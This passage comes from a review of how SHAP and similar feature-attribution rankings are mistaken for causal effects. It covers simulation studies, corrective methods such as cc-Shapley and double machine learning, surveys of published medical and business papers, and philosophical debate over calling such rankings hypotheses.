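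A good model must therefore lower its prediction as breakfast gets larger, because a large breakfast can explain a high glucose reading in someone without diabetes. With two features, the Shapley value of carbohydrate is the average of its contribution alone and its contribution when added to the glucose reading. The first is zero because carbohydrate is unrelated to diabetes, and the second is negative for a large breakfast. The Shapley value for a large breakfast is therefore negative, which, if interpreted causally, would mean that carbohydrates protect people from diabetes.

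Carbohydrate is a suppressor variable here, a feature that improves a prediction by removing noise from another feature. The graph is breakfast → glucose ← diabetes, so glucose is a collider, as hospital admission was for age and kidney disease. The bias here comes from giving the model the collider as an input, whereas in the kidney example it came from studying only inpatients.

A score suggesting that breakfast prevents diabetes is easy to dismiss, but a similar score for an unfamiliar protein might well lead to a study. Even a well-known cause can get a score with the wrong sign. In a second simulation by Martin and Haufe, a high body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, and both BMI and diabetes raise two blood sugar measurements. When the model includes those measurements, a high BMI gets a negative Shapley value.

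### The cc-Shapley correction

Martin and Haufe propose a fix called cc-Shapley, for "causal context". The Shapley values in their examples average the change in the prediction when feature Xⱼ joins a set S of other features:

E[Y | Xⱼ, S] − E[Y | S]

The corrected version sets the features in S by intervention, while still merely observing Xⱼ:

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

The score for carbohydrate is calculated as if someone had set each patient's glucose. The glucose value then carries no information about diabetes or breakfast, so carbohydrate scores zero. The score for glucose is calculated as if someone had set each patient's breakfast. Nothing else in the graph affects breakfast, so setting it is equivalent to observing it, and the information about breakfast now counts towards the score for glucose. In the second simulation, a high BMI correctly gets a positive score.

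Martin and Haufe prove that their method always gives a feature a score of zero if every path in the graph between it and the outcome is blocked when no other feature is known. To get this guarantee, they give up the completeness of ordinary SHAP values.

A cc-Shapley value does not measure the effect of changing a feature. Glucose scores highly even though, in this graph, diabetes raises glucose and lowering glucose would not remove the diabetes. The method is deliberately designed this way, because if every feature were set by intervention, no feature in the breakfast example would get a score. Confounding also still affects the values. Insulin would still get a positive score in the kidney simulation, because part of that score compares people on insulin with the average patient.

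The correction also requires the causal graph. Given a graph, an analyst can estimate how each variable depends on its direct causes, simulate the interventions, and fit new models for every feature and every set S. This takes a lot of computing when there are many features, and it assumes that no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones. Martin and Haufe used a published graph for a test on real protein measurements. For a test on 3,000 randomly generated linear systems, they used an algorithm that can infer the graph from the data if the noise is not normally distributed. But a team that already had a reliable graph could read the causes from it and wouldn't need a ranking to suggest them.

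### Bugs, discounts and advertising

The documentation for the SHAP software includes a warning against causal readings, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, which SHAP's creator, Scott Lundberg, wrote with Dillon, LaRiviere and others. The article simulates 10,000 customers who either renew a subscription or let it lapse. A boosted tree model predicts renewal from eight features. The data leave out two other variables, how much a customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer ran into.

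SHAP ranks discounts, advertising spending and reported bugs as the three most important features. It gets the direction of the effect wrong for discounts and shows effects for advertising spending and reported bugs, which have none.

| Feature | Association with renewal according to SHAP | True effect on renewal | Source of the association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported bugs | Positive | None | Customers who need the product use it more and report more bugs |
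| Discount | Negative | Slightly positive | Sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who need the product less |
| Advertising spending | Positive | None | The company spends more on heavy users and after a recent upgrade |
| State of the economy | Positive | Positive | A real effect, unrelated to the other features |

The results for bugs and discounts are strange enough that a team would probably investigate them, but the result for advertising looks sensible. As Dillon and colleagues point out, a company could act on it and discover the mistake only when higher spending did not bring more renewals.

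The advertising error occurs even though the model includes both confounders, monthly usage and time since the last upgrade. Regularisation favours simple models, and advertising spending summarises the two confounders in a single number, so the model relies partly on it instead of on them. Including every confounder in the model is therefore not enough to make a SHAP value causal.

### Double machine learning

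Dillon and colleagues then reanalyse advertising with double machine learning, a method for estimating the effect of one chosen feature when the data include all of its confounders. It has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the chosen feature (here advertising spending) from the possible confounders, and subtract its predictions from the actual values.
2. Train a second model to predict the outcome (renewal) from the same confounders, and subtract its predictions in the same way.
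3. Fit a model that predicts what is left of the outcome from what is left of the feature. In the simplest version this is a straight line, and its slope is the estimated effect.

The first step isolates the part of advertising spending that usage, upgrades and the other controls do not account for. If advertising works, customers who got more of it than expected should also renew more often than expected.

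The earlier dose example shows why this removes confounding. The dose was severity plus noise, and the symptom score was −dose + 3 · severity. When severity is known exactly, subtracting the dose predicted from it leaves only the noise. The symptom score predicted from severity is 2 · severity, and subtracting that from the actual score leaves minus the noise. Regressing the second remainder on the first gives a slope of −1, the true effect of the drug.

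The method correctly finds no evidence that advertising has an effect (P = 0.85). The P-value means that if advertising had no effect, 85% of samples would give an estimate at least as far from zero as this one. On its own, this is weak evidence that the effect is zero. Advertising spending hardly varies among simulated customers with the same usage and upgrade date, so the method might also have missed a small real effect.

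The method fails for discounts, estimating a large negative effect when the true effect is slightly positive, because it cannot adjust for how much each customer needs the product. The dose example fails in the same way if severity is not recorded. There is then nothing to subtract, and the slope of symptoms on dose is +0.5, the same as in the predictive model. Dillon and colleagues see two main solutions. A company can measure the missing variable or something closely related to it, or it can introduce some randomness, ideally with an experiment.

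The analyst also has to choose which features to control for. Sales calls raise renewals partly by leading to other interactions with the customer, so controlling for those interactions hides part of the calls' benefit. When it is unclear whether a feature is a confounder or a consequence, Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to control for it, since this tends to hide real effects rather than create false ones. The breakfast example is an exception, because controlling for glucose creates an association between breakfast and diabetes where none existed.

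Shapley values designed for the purpose can help researchers choose controls. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) uses them to score how much each variable contributes to confounding between a chosen treatment and the outcome. In a simulation with four variables, the method assigned nearly all of the confounding to the one true confounder. When the treatment was random, the scores disappeared, as they should. But the method scores only recorded variables, so it cannot reveal that another variable, such as a customer's need for the product, is missing.

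### Signs and rankings in linear data

The designers of these examples built a trap into each one. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, who also examined how business researchers use SHAP and LIME, tested the two methods on data that should be easy to explain. In their main simulation, a linear formula with a little noise decides whether each of 5,000 people gets a loan. A neural network predicts the decisions with an AUROC of 0.93. Ragodos and colleagues then compare the explanations for 100 applicants with the true slopes in three ways:

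- **Sign:** how often does a feature's score have the same sign as its slope?
- **Ranking:** how well does the order of the scores match the order of the slopes?
- **Top features:** how many of the k highest-ranked features are among the k with the largest effects?

SHAP did no better than random numbers on sign and ranking. LIME did better than SHAP on all three tests, but still made many mistakes.

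SHAP did poorly partly because the test counts a SHAP value as wrong when its sign differs from the slope's. In a linear model, a SHAP value is the slope times the person's difference from the average, so the signs differ for anyone below the average. One simulated applicant, John, had no late payments, and SHAP gave this feature his largest positive score. Late payments reduce the chance of a loan, so a positive score makes sense for someone who has none, but the test counts it as an error because the slope is negative. A researcher who plots SHAP values against feature values, as many do, would see the right direction.

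John's negative score for being married is a real error, because marriage slightly improves the chance of a loan in the simulation.

To separate the two problems, Ragodos and colleagues divided each SHAP value by the distance between the person's feature value and the average, to recover an estimate of the slope. The average rank correlation with the true order rose from about 0 to about 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match. The signs became more accurate for most features but less accurate for marriage and for having a cosigner, which are correlated in the data.

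Correlation between features accounts for some of the remaining errors. In the original data, married applicants are more likely to have a cosigner, and the credit score depends on other features such as late payments. When Ragodos and colleagues made all the features independent, SHAP and LIME ranked them more accurately. When marriage and cosigners were linked, both methods almost never gave the right sign for the effect of marriage.

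Another 100 simulated datasets had independent features and no noise, which is close to ideal for both methods. The number of features ranged from 3 to 100, and the models classified between 82% and 99% of new cases correctly. With more than 20 features, SHAP generally got the sign right less than half the time. Even with a perfect model, SHAP would get only about half the signs right, because its sign reverses when a case is below average on a feature, as about half of cases are. But LIME, whose weights are supposed to be slopes, also fell to about half, so this reversal cannot be the whole explanation. A model with more features also has more ways to predict well with the wrong slopes.

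Several other remedies helped to some extent:

- More accurate models gave better explanations, but even at an AUROC of 0.99 the explanations contained errors.
- A network with 2 hidden units gave better explanations than one with 100, at almost the same accuracy.
- LIME improved when it used 10,000 altered copies of each record instead of 1,000 and gave distant copies more weight.
- Averaging explanations over ten networks helped LIME but made no significant difference to SHAP.

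Ragodos and colleagues also tried a combination of these remedies on real home loan applications, and the explanations came closer to the coefficients of a published regression. They treat those coefficients as the truth, but the coefficients of a single regression may not be comparable causal effects (the Table 2 fallacy). This test therefore measures agreement with another model, and the simulated data provide stronger evidence.

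### Randomly drawn causal systems

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, compare many methods on thousands of randomly drawn causal systems, some with hidden confounders. They rescale each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and define its effect as

τᵢ = ( E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)] ) / (standard deviation of Y)

Each method had to estimate this effect for every feature, in 500 new systems for each of eight settings. The settings differed in the number of features, the shape of the relationships and the type of noise.

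| Method | Correlation with the true effects, lowest to highest setting |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.34 to 0.64 |
| Plain correlation with the outcome | 0.52 to 0.64 |
| Double machine learning | 0.38 to 0.57 |
| FADO | 0.79 to 0.98 |

SHAP values contain some information about causal effects, at least in systems like these. But they did no better in any of the eight settings than the plain correlation between each feature and the outcome, which requires no black-box model. This is probably because plain correlation includes the effect a cause has through mediators, while SHAP largely attributes that effect to the mediators. The low scores for double machine learning are not a fair measure of the method, because Flaxman and colleagues applied it to every feature in turn. It is meant for one treatment, with controls the analyst has chosen for that treatment.

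FADO, the method they propose, is a neural network trained on about 1.2 million simulated datasets, together with the true effects in each. Given a new table of data, it estimates the effect of every feature at once, without a causal graph. Flaxman and colleagues also compared it with SHAP on small systems in which one feature has a known role. These are averages over 50 systems of each type:

| Role of the feature | True effect | SHAP | FADO |
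|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause of the outcome | 1.33 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Cause that acts through a recorded mediator | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| No effect, but shares a recorded confounder with the outcome | 0 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Effect of the outcome | 0 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Collider, an effect of both the outcome and another feature | 0 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

SHAP gives the same score, 0.52, to a direct cause and to an effect of the outcome, so a researcher could not use the ranking to distinguish them. It also gives a score near zero to a cause that acts through a mediator, just as it underrated smoking in the kidney simulation. SHAP handles the confounded feature well because the model includes the confounder. FADO separates the causes from the other features, but it estimates the first two effects at about half their true size.

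These results somewhat favour FADO, because the test systems came from the same families of simulations as its training data. When several causal systems could have produced the same data, FADO can at best average their effects, weighted by how common each system was in training. Its correlation with the true effects was lower with hidden confounders (0.83) and in linear systems with normally distributed noise (0.79), where it is often impossible to tell from the data which variable causes which. With 64 features in densely connected systems, the correlation fell to 0.36, even for a version trained on tables of that width. FADO's 95% intervals were also too narrow. Across five types of system, they contained the true effect only 39% to 82% of the time.

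FADO made larger mistakes outside the simulations. One test used a light tunnel, a laboratory device in which researchers can set each lamp and measure its effect on a sensor reading. FADO gave its highest score, 0.92, to another sensor that had no effect on that reading, and only 0.66 to the blue lamp, the strongest real cause. However, its uncertainty estimates for sensors of this kind were high.

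Another test used a marketing experiment that randomly assigned 42,613 customers to receive an e-mail or not and recorded who then visited the website. Flaxman and colleagues added a column equal to the outcome plus noise. This column has no effect on visits, but FADO estimated its effect at 1.03. FADO estimated the e-mail's effect at −0.01, whereas the experiment showed an effect of 0.22. The method thus ranked an effect of the outcome as the top candidate cause, although it had correctly scored such a variable at zero in the small simulated systems.

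FADO did better on data from 124 real randomised trials, where its treatment estimates correlated at 0.85 with the trial results. But these trials assigned treatment at random, so a simple comparison of the two groups already estimates the effect. The result is therefore little evidence of how well FADO would handle confounding in ordinary patient records.

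## How often published studies and readers make the causal leap

Simulations show that treating a feature ranking as a list of causes can lead to mistakes, and surveys of published papers give a rough idea of how often researchers do this. Two of the surveys cover medical prediction studies in general, and one covers SHAP and LIME in business research.

### Prediction and causation in medical journals

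In *Prediction or causality?*, Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021) examined 180 observational studies, 30 from each of six fields: cardiology, clinical epidemiology, neurology, general and internal medicine, nephrology and surgery. In each field, they started with the January 2018 issue of the highest-ranked journal and worked down the rankings until they had 30 studies.

They then compared each paper's research question, statistics, results and discussion with what one would expect of a causal study and a prediction study. A causal study, for example, should adjust for confounders, whereas a prediction study can use any variable that predicts well. They counted a paper as conflated if it mixed the two approaches, unless it had both aims and handled each correctly.

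By this standard, 46 of the 180 studies (26%, 95% confidence interval 19% to 33%) conflated prediction and causation. Conflation was more common in prediction studies (18 of 47, or 38%) than in causal studies (28 of 127, or 22%). The remaining six studies had both aims and kept them apart.

Romo, Barcellini and colleagues (2025), in *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature*, adapted the same questions for 40 cohort studies of drug-resistant tuberculosis that included patients' HIV status. They classified 32 (80%) as conflating prediction and causality.

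| Error | Ramspek and colleagues | Romo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Causal study chose adjustment variables by how well they predicted the outcome | 25 of 127 (20%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Prediction study interpreted predictors as causes | 14 of 47 (30%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Prediction study proposed interventions on its predictors | No separate count | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Prediction study listed residual confounding as a limitation | 5 of 47 (11%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |

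The totals of 26% and 80% are not directly comparable. Ramspek and colleagues sampled leading journals, while Romo and colleagues covered one narrow topic in any journal in the MEDLINE database. Romo and colleagues also looked for the Table 2 fallacy, which they found in six of the seven papers where it could apply. The two surveys' figures are closer for the causal interpretation of predictors (30% and 50%), the error most relevant to feature rankings, but the 50% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 30 papers.

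The tuberculosis survey also shows that the leap tends to happen in the discussion section. The statistical approach was purely predictive in 27 of the 40 papers, but the discussion was purely predictive in only two. Twenty discussions were entirely causal, and 17 were partly causal and partly predictive.

### Business papers that use SHAP and LIME

Ragodos and colleagues, who tested SHAP and LIME on simulated loan data, also surveyed how business researchers use the two methods. Their search returned more than 700 papers from 2018 to 2024, and they went through these until they had 150 that used SHAP or LIME to explain a model. SHAP appeared in 91% of the 150 and LIME in 14%.

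In 42% of the papers, the researchers clearly used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data. Another 15% were ambiguous, and the rest only described the model. Leading journals published 76% of the papers that clearly drew such conclusions, close to their 73% share of the whole sample.

Ragodos and colleagues were looking for claims about how the outcome varies with a feature in the data, which they regard as descriptive unless further assumptions hold, so the 42% is not a count of causal claims. Some of the wording they quote is plainly causal, such as that increasing the three top-ranked features would increase the outcome. Other examples are milder. When a paper uses Shapley values to "identify and rank relevant" features, "relevant" may only mean relevant to the prediction.

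### What the coders counted

Coders have to make similar judgements about medical papers. One study in the sample of Ramspek and colleagues found that markers of inflammation predicted cardiovascular disease, and suggested that future studies test whether these markers could be treatment targets. Another presented a dementia risk score and reported that a higher body mass index had "some protective effects". Ramspek and colleagues coded both as conflated. The claim about body mass index could mislead a patient directly. The suggestion about inflammation only proposes a hypothesis, and a coder who considers that a legitimate use of a prediction model would have been more lenient with that paper.

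One reviewer coded those 180 studies and consulted a second on the 15 that seemed uncertain. Romo and colleagues used two independent coders, who then settled their disagreements. The business survey's description of its coding gives no figure for agreement between coders.

Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2024), in *SPIN-PM*, offer a framework to identify misleading or overoptimistic reporting in prediction studies. They accept that some judgements will remain partly subjective, such as whether a "may" or "could" makes a claim acceptable, and recommend measuring how well raters agree. But the seven practices they define concern a model's performance and where people can use it, so a survey based on them would miss most causal readings of predictors.

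A causal sentence in a paper may harm no one, because the claim may be true or doctors may wait for a trial before acting on it. None of the three surveys tracked what happened after publication. Romo and colleagues cite one case of likely harm, in which people misread predictive studies as evidence that smoking protects against Covid-19. This contributed to unproductive research on nicotine and possibly to more smoking.

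### SHAP in clinical prediction papers

There appears to be no survey of how often medical papers that use SHAP make causal claims. Sarpong and Commey report that published papers have treated attributions as measures of a feature's importance "for the underlying phenomenon", but they give no counts. The rate in medicine is therefore unknown, and figures from business research or older medical prediction studies may not apply.

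SHAP is very common in these papers. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies that predicted death or other outcomes for adults with sepsis in intensive care. Of these, 64 explained their model in some way, most often with SHAP. An earlier review of cardiovascular risk models, *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence Models for Time-to-Event Outcome*, found that only 6 of the 25 studies that interpreted their model used SHAP, while 14 used other measures of feature importance. The reviews cover different diseases and kinds of model, so the difference is only weak evidence that SHAP has become more common.

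Most explanations in the sepsis studies ranked features across all patients. The features researchers highlighted most often included age, lactate and exposure to vasopressors, which are drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors give vasopressors to very sick patients, so a high ranking is not evidence that the drugs cause harm, just as insulin's top ranking in the kidney simulation was not. Finding the same features in many studies would not be independent confirmation either, because 69 of the 75 studies used versions of MIMIC, a public collection of intensive care records.

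SHAP is popular partly because researchers expect clinicians to want an explanation. Orozco-Romero, Pariona-Torres and Cornejo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification*, reviewed 47 studies from 2025 and 2026 on detecting type 2 diabetes and predicting its complications. They consider the transparency SHAP and LIME offer indispensable for using such models in clinical decision support. Boosted trees, which need a post-hoc explanation, were the dominant model type in both this review and the sepsis review.

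### Papers that carry a disclaimer

Medical papers that use SHAP now often warn against a causal interpretation. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a study of patients with bleeding in the brain, states that SHAP measures importance within the model and "does not infer causality", and asks readers to treat the interpretations as hypotheses. But this warning comes at the end of a passage headed "SHAP and causal inference analysis", which also describes a causal graph of possible pathways to a poor outcome. Although the paper calls this analysis exploratory, the heading encourages a causal interpretation. *A machine learning-based online prediction model for recurrence risk*, about liver abscesses, also distinguishes statistical associations from plausible causes.

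Some papers warn against reading their explanations causally and mostly follow that warning. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, predicted live births from 7,773 cycles of fertility treatment. SHAP ranked the woman's age first and embryo quality second. The paper warns that a high SHAP value is not evidence that changing a feature would change the chance of a live birth. The model includes several features that a clinic could change, such as the number of embryos transferred and the treatment protocol, but the paper does not recommend changing any of them. Its practical advice is to prioritize recording the model's eight features, and it repeats the warning there. Some causal language remains, such as the statement that age "exerts greater influence", although few people would dispute that age affects fertility.

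*Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* is less consistent. It describes its SHAP rankings as hypothesis-generating and specific to the model, but it also calls snacking and eating frequency "determinants," a word from its title that suggests causes. Five clinicians found the explanations potentially helpful for planning care after surgery, but the paper says this is not evidence of clinical benefit. A reader could still conclude that snacking less would help patients stay free of diabetes. That may be true, but the ranking is poor evidence for it, because patients who still need insulin may snack to avoid low blood sugar.

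These papers are too few to show how often researchers disregard their own disclaimers. Measuring that would require coders to record warnings and recommendations separately. The tuberculosis survey suggests that researchers who avoid causal language may still recommend interventions. Of the 19 prediction papers that proposed interventions, five did so without interpreting their predictors as causes.

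### How readers interpret explanations

Readers may take a paper's top-ranked features for causes even when the paper is careful. Ramspek and colleagues describe a 2012 survey by Zalpuri et al. of 435 people at a transfusion conference. Forty percent thought that a stepwise regression, in which a statistical procedure chooses the variables, was a valid way to adjust for confounding.

Studies of clinicians have mostly asked whether they like and understand the explanations. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular staff, participants strongly supported SHAP, though one admitted to not knowing what a SHAP value was. Another approved of the ranking because it put NT-proBNP first, as the clinician would have guessed. The heart releases this protein when it is under strain, so it is a good predictor largely because it is an effect of heart disease. The clinician's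 approval does not show whether they knew this. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* compared SHAP with two other kinds of explanation, but it also measured perceptions and preferences, and had only ten participants. No published experiment seems to have shown clinicians a SHAP ranking and asked which features they would change to help a patient.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists as they used SHAP to explore data on Titanic passengers. Novices tended to follow the SHAP plots, while experts started with hypotheses and consulted the plots selectively. On ten questions about the model's outputs, novices answered 81% correctly and experts 74%, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. The questions tested whether participants could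 interpret the explanations, so the scores do not show how many would have mistaken a predictor of survival for a cause.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) examined a broader mistake, in which people read into an explanation something it doesn't specify. All the explanations in the study had high fidelity. Counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to differ for the prediction to change, were among the harder to understand but misled people less.

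The most direct evidence on causal beliefs comes from *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022). In its first experiment, 93 members of the public advised a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, expensive clothes and an office plant. One group heard nothing about AI. A second learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

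Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with each factor to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it. The explanations made participants more willing to recommend a factor (P < 0.001 compared with either other group), but did not significantly change how strongly they expected people with it to earn more, compared with the prediction alone (P = 0.36). The effect on recommendations was small, with group membership accounting for about 3% of the variation (η² = 0.03). It was not significant for a degree or the choice between public and private sector, which most people already considered causes of higher pay.

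A second experiment with 271 people replicated the effect and tested a disclaimer. Half of the participants read that AI systems learn correlations and that a factor correlated with salary does not necessarily cause it. Among those who also read the explanations, the disclaimer reduced the recommendations (P = 0.01) to about the same level as among people who had seen only the prediction.

This suggests that disclaimers may help. But a feature ranking may affect people differently from a sentence about what would have changed the prediction, and clinicians know much more about disease than the public does about an AI system. The participants also saw the note on its own page and again before answering, so it was much harder to miss than a sentence in a paper's methods or discussion section.

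## Is it enough to call the result a hypothesis?

Papers that warn against a causal reading of SHAP often describe their rankings as hypothesis-generating instead. Behind that description is an argument, which goes roughly as follows:

- A hypothesis may come from anywhere, including a dream or a black-box model.
- Researchers test a hypothesis before anyone acts on it, and the test does not depend on where the hypothesis came from.
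- A false hypothesis will fail its test, so a ranking that mixes causes with mere associations does no harm.

Few philosophers would reject a hypothesis because of its origin. The claims about testing and harm are more doubtful. A test can repeat the error that produced the hypothesis, and a ranking also influences which hypotheses go untested.

### Discovery and justification

The argument relies on a distinction between how people arrive at an idea and how they show that it is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, scholars began to draw this distinction explicitly in the 19th century. In 1840, William Whewell separated the "happy thought" that begins a discovery from the work of developing and verifying it, and held that no rules could produce such thoughts. Philosophers later called the two sides the context of discovery and the context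 of justification, terms that many people associate with Hans Reichenbach. It became a widespread view that an idea's merit does not depend on how someone arrived at it, just as a proof is no weaker if its author first guessed the theorem in a dream.

Whewell did, however, consider some sources of ideas better than others. He thought that a lucky observation helps only a prepared mind, and compared such an observation to the spark that fires a gun already loaded and aimed.

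Duede (2022) notes in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that some philosophers divide discovery into having an idea and deciding to pursue it. A SHAP ranking mostly affects the decision to pursue, because someone had already thought to record every feature on the list, and the ranking influences which ones a team studies next. Pursuing an idea requires money, staff and sometimes patients, so a team can choose badly even if it never claims the idea is true.

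### Explanation as exploration

Duede argues that a model's opacity matters when scientists treat its outputs as findings, but not when they use the outputs to decide what to investigate. In one of his examples, from mathematics, researchers suspected that the geometric and algebraic properties of knots were connected, so they trained a neural network to predict an algebraic property, the signature, from the geometric ones. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers then measured how sensitive its error was to each input, which drew their attention to three of the geometric properties. They formed a conjecture, found counterexamples, and proved a revised version without relying on the network.

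In Duede's other example, a network predicted the locations of earthquake aftershocks with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. The researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. According to Duede, the revised theory is justified by its fit with physics and by its own predictions, regardless of how the network works.

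These cases show that a black box can lead to sound results. But the mathematicians could settle their conjecture conclusively with a proof, without a study that recruits patients, and the conjecture was not about the effects of an intervention. Duede himself treats high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis differently, because in those uses the model's output is the basis for a decision.

Zednik and Boelsen (2020), in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, defend the explanations as well as the models. They accept that SHAP can help identify a regularity that a model has learned but cannot show whether the regularity is causal. They expect more from counterfactual explanations. In their invented example, a counterfactual explanation for a diabetes model combines weight loss with the absence of sleep apnoea. Researchers might then investigate whether excess weight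 causes diabetes only in people who also have sleep apnoea. They call such explanations "imperfect guides" to causes, because a scientific model can be false. The later journal version, *Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), refers to starting points for investigating "(potentially) causal relationships".

A more accurate model is not always a better guide. In the earlier dose example, the model was the best possible predictor given its inputs, but someone following a counterfactual explanation of it would have lowered the dose of a drug that helps.

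*Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2019) makes a more conditional case, based on the difference between "how-possibly" and "how-actually" explanations. The economist Thomas Schelling simulated a neighbourhood in which people moved if fewer than 30% of their neighbours were of their own type. The neighbourhood became segregated, which shows how segregation could arise from individual preferences alone. To explain how it actually arose in a real city, researchers need evidence that people there move for this reason. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that it limits understanding more than opacity does.

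Sullivan applies this to Deep Patient, a neural network that predicts future illnesses from medical records. It was unexpectedly bad at predicting diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so how often patients are tested does not distinguish those who will develop it. Sullivan infers that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. On this account, Deep Patient suggests hypotheses, but researchers need further evidence, such as clinical trials or long-term studies, to find out what causes the diseases.

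Schelling's simulation contains a proposed cause, the preference for similar neighbours, whereas Deep Patient contains only associations. Jensen (2026) argues in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that Sullivan overstates how much such models explain, and that the main obstacle is uncertainty about the causal mechanisms behind the associations they find.

Broadbent and Grote (2022), in *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?*, go furthest by rejecting the rule that machine learning in epidemiology must either serve causal inference or limit itself to forecasting. The usual reason for the rule is that predicting an outcome is different from knowing how to change it. For example, a barometer can forecast a storm, but moving its needle does not change the weather. They consider four possible grounds for the rule: the definition of causation, its metaphysics, the need for justified beliefs, and practical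 usefulness. They conclude that each supports caution but does not justify the rule. A model's recommendation might work before anyone can explain why.

Broadbent and Grote also see a positive reason to proceed. Researchers must define variables before they can draw a causal graph, and their definitions may be poor. Obesity, for example, might turn out to be several conditions with different causes, and an unconstrained search might find better categories. This argument supports methods that form new groupings of patients or measurements, but it gives little support to a SHAP ranking, which scores features that somebody has already defined. Broadbent and Grote acknowledge that they had no example of an application to a classic public health problem.

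In *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, the cardiologist Komatsu (2026) makes a similar case for clinical research. Komatsu points out that researchers may have no hypothesis to start from when a disease is new or affects an organ that is difficult to biopsy, such as the aorta or brain. Doctors first recognised Kawasaki disease, for example, from a small number of cases. Komatsu includes SHAP among the exploratory methods, grants that its values do not imply causation, and asks researchers to check that their results are stable and to validate them in independent data. These checks protect against chance findings but not against confounding, which can recur in the new data.

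### Explanations for clinicians

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) defends giving explanations to doctors who use a model's predictions. It argues, in reply to critics, that a post-hoc explanation can be useful even if it only approximates how the model reached its output. It cites a study in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they saw heatmaps of the image regions that most influenced the prediction. With the heatmaps, the radiologists were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

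Hatherley and colleagues also argue that explanations can improve functional understanding, such as the ability to predict how a model's output changes with its input, and can help doctors justify their decisions. They acknowledge that the evidence is mixed and that explanations have made some human-AI teams perform worse.

This defence concerns a different use of explanations. A radiologist wants to know whether an image shows a lesion, and a heatmap may help by revealing that the model relied on something irrelevant. A researcher choosing a treatment to test wants to know what would happen to patients if someone changed a feature, and better lesion detection is no evidence about that. A ranking that misleads the researcher about causes may still help a doctor judge a prediction.

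### A perfect model with a perfect explanation

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that a perfectly reliable model, explained with perfect fidelity, may not reveal how a disease works. Researchers check a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happened, and an explanation's fidelity (which Oh and Jin call faithfulness) by comparing it with the model. Neither check compares the model's internal structure with the causes of the disease. This argument applies even if the explanation describes the model perfectly, whereas the impossibility theorems for attributions concern what scores reveal about a model.

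In the first of Oh and Jin's three cases, networks trained to detect a viral infection on chest X-rays relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an image. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so the markers helped predict the diagnosis. The explanations correctly showed this reliance but presented the markers the same way as real signs of disease. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals, which exposed the problem.

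Next, suppose that the misleading feature, perhaps the way staff position patients for an X-ray, predicts the diagnosis in every population that researchers can test. A model that relies on positioning would then make the same predictions as one that relies on signs of disease, so no test of accuracy could tell them apart. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would reveal which model is which, but by assumption the data contain no such patient. Researchers would have to alter an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way, and both require knowledge that comes from neither the model nor its explanation.

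Finally, two models could be right about every possible patient and use no misleading features, yet only one of them might work in the same way as the disease. Both would have perfect reliability, and each could have an explanation with perfect fidelity. A scientist who took the explanation as an account of the disease would be right only with that one model, and the two checks would not show which model the scientist had. An analyst could force the model to follow a known causal structure, but knowledge of that structure would again have come from elsewhere.

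Oh and Jin conclude that reliability and fidelity cannot establish a how-actually claim. They add that even a how-possibly claim needs outside support before it can count as a candidate hypothesis. Researchers must relate the claim to existing theory, find that it agrees with evidence from systems they already understand, or be able to test it. Otherwise they cannot tell features that matter to the disease from features that only help the model predict.

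A hypothesis only has to be testable, which is a modest requirement. Researchers can test most features in a medical dataset somehow, so a team may still call its ranking a list of hypotheses. But the team may not cite the model's accuracy and the explanation's fidelity as proof that an item on the list is a cause.

The argument also doesn't establish whether top-ranked features are more likely than others to be causes. Flaxman and colleagues simulated randomly drawn systems and found that SHAP values correlated with true effects, but no better than the features' plain correlations with the outcome did. Laboratory experiments have also supported some hypotheses suggested by explanations. A ranking can therefore contain some evidence about causes, and its value depends on how much evidence it contains and on the consequences of mistakes.

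### The cost of a bad list

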